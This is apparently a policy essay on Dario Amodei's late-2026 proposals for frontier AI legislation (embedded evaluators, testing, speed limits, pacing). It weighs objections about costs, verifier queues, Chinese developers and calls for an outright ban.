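Amodei's plan of September 2026 had three steps, which could overlap. First, each frontier company would have embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. For the United States, that meant seeking agreement with China on safety while keeping controls on chip exports.

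Amodei thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if companies spend the time on alignment.

By late November the first step was partly under way, while the second had run into the dispute over an antitrust waiver and the consumers' lawsuit. On 30 November Amodei turned to legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on a conservative site, nonetheless gives a detailed outline of his five principles:

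1. **Risk assessment:** companies would assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. They would publicly disclose serious incidents and show sensitive material to evaluators or regulators.
2. **Testing and auditing:** government agencies or licensed organisations would test for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
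3. **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company would have to admit them, whether they came from the government or from licensed private bodies.
4. **A speed limit:** a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would probably be exempt.
5. **Pacing:** an agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each, and block models that crossed a threshold without them.

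The first three would require all companies to follow practices that some already follow. The last two would restrict how fast AI improves, which is not an aim of the 2023 pledges or the Accord. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want obeying the rules to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. His position on lawsuits partly answers the complaint that his September essay left out liability.

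Amodei had already asked for mandatory tests in June, before this proposal, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. The policy framework that Anthropic published that month would require large developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. It would also create a system for rating and assigning evaluators to stop companies from choosing a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

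### Whether law replaces the coordination argument or completes it

Amodei does not think voluntary action is enough, because a company can refuse to take part. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", he writes, in a passage quoted by thezvi. Critics of the White House pledges made much the same point in 2023.

In one sense his proposal completes the argument for shared pledges, because a law that applies to every company gives a careful company more assurance about its rivals than their promises do. Such a law can also punish companies that would rather pull ahead than comply. Voluntary steps are still useful because they let companies and officials find out what works before it becomes law. Congress can learn from METR's redactions and OpenAI's lists of approved employees that a law requiring companies to admit evaluators needs to specify what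 the evaluators can see.

But Amodei has given up a stronger claim, that companies can hold the whole industry to a standard through promises, hiring and reputation. If the race to the top were strong enough to bring every developer up to that standard, Anthropic wouldn't need an agency with the power to block models. The history of INPO supports his change of emphasis, since the most thorough system of peer pressure in American industry still needed a regulator when one company ignored the pressure.

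Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He told readers to judge the company by its lobbying, and said it had supported only one federal bill, a draft that would have overridden some state laws and contained none of the essay's recommendations. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that the draft would also have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models that did not threaten imminent catastrophe.

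Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted, and that Anthropic would revise the part on state law. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said the draft was meant to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model with inadequate safeguards. His statement came before the November essay, so Anthropic may have changed its position since. Its response to a strong bill written by someone else would be better evidence than another essay.

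### Costs, queues and the size threshold

David Sacks makes the familiar charge that strict rules would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. He also expects that an agency to approve models would cause long waits for testing and approval, and calls it a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue Americans' driving licences. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He accepted that big chains probably find such rules easier to follow, but argued that the public is still better off with them.

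The FRONTIER Act would require ongoing outside verification, its most expensive duty, only from companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also argues that the law should target large developers, because a rule based on the features of a model, such as the computing power used to train it, can quickly go out of date.

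One objection to Anthropic's draft bill, quoted by Hot Air, is that it defined frontier models as those trained with 10^25 calculations, when the leading models now take about 10^27. On those figures, the draft would have counted models trained with about 1 per cent of the computing power of the leading ones. That fits badly with Amodei's claim that he wants to burden only the leaders, although a revenue test like California's could still spare small companies.

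Queues are harder to avoid, because few people have the skills to evaluate frontier models. Suppose three licensed verifiers can each assess two models a quarter, and companies submit nine. Three models must wait, even if all nine are safe. The delay would hurt a company with one product more than a company with ten. The FRONTIER Act would have a government auditor study the supply of verifiers every year, which would reveal a shortage but wouldn't add verifiers.

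### Developers abroad

An American law can't make a laboratory in Beijing admit evaluators or wait 90 days. Hot Air argues that Amodei's plan would therefore restrain only American companies. It cites a ranking in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, was 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra, and reports that Chinese models with downloadable weights can cost as little as one-thirtieth of the price of American ones. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering".

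This is a strong objection to a long or indefinite American slowdown, but a weaker one to audits or a wait of a few weeks. Amodei answers that the United States can afford reasonable precautions because it is ahead and can slow China by other means, including three bills on exports and chips. One close result in one ranking doesn't prove him wrong about the lead, but if the lead is very small, even a short delay could erase it.

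Chinese officials may also have their own reasons to be careful. China's AI safety framework warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and the United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither the warning nor the hotline is close to a shared limit on the speed of AI development. Such a limit would also need a way for each country to check the other, and according to Hot Air, it is doubtful that any Chinese company would admit Western auditors.

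### Critics who want a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote after Amodei published his principles.

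Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that the proposed waiting periods were too short and that progress could still accelerate dramatically. Suppose AI became so good at research that each model could build a better successor in 30 days. Without a speed limit, a company could produce about twelve generations a year. If each new model had to wait 90 days before starting work on the next, the cycle would take 120 days. That would prevent the most extreme acceleration, but the company could still produce about three generations a year. Amodei's fifth principle could stop progress at a threshold, so Yoon's objection depends partly on how strict the agency would be.

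Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that any agency could do this well. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so a system that judges models one at a time could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams. The risk is serious if the agency treats a passed test as proof of safety. The agency could instead refuse permission until the company had positive evidence that the model was safe, but that would bring back Sacks's queues. A ban has a similar difficulty, because officials would have to judge, before a model was built, whether it would surpass human abilities.
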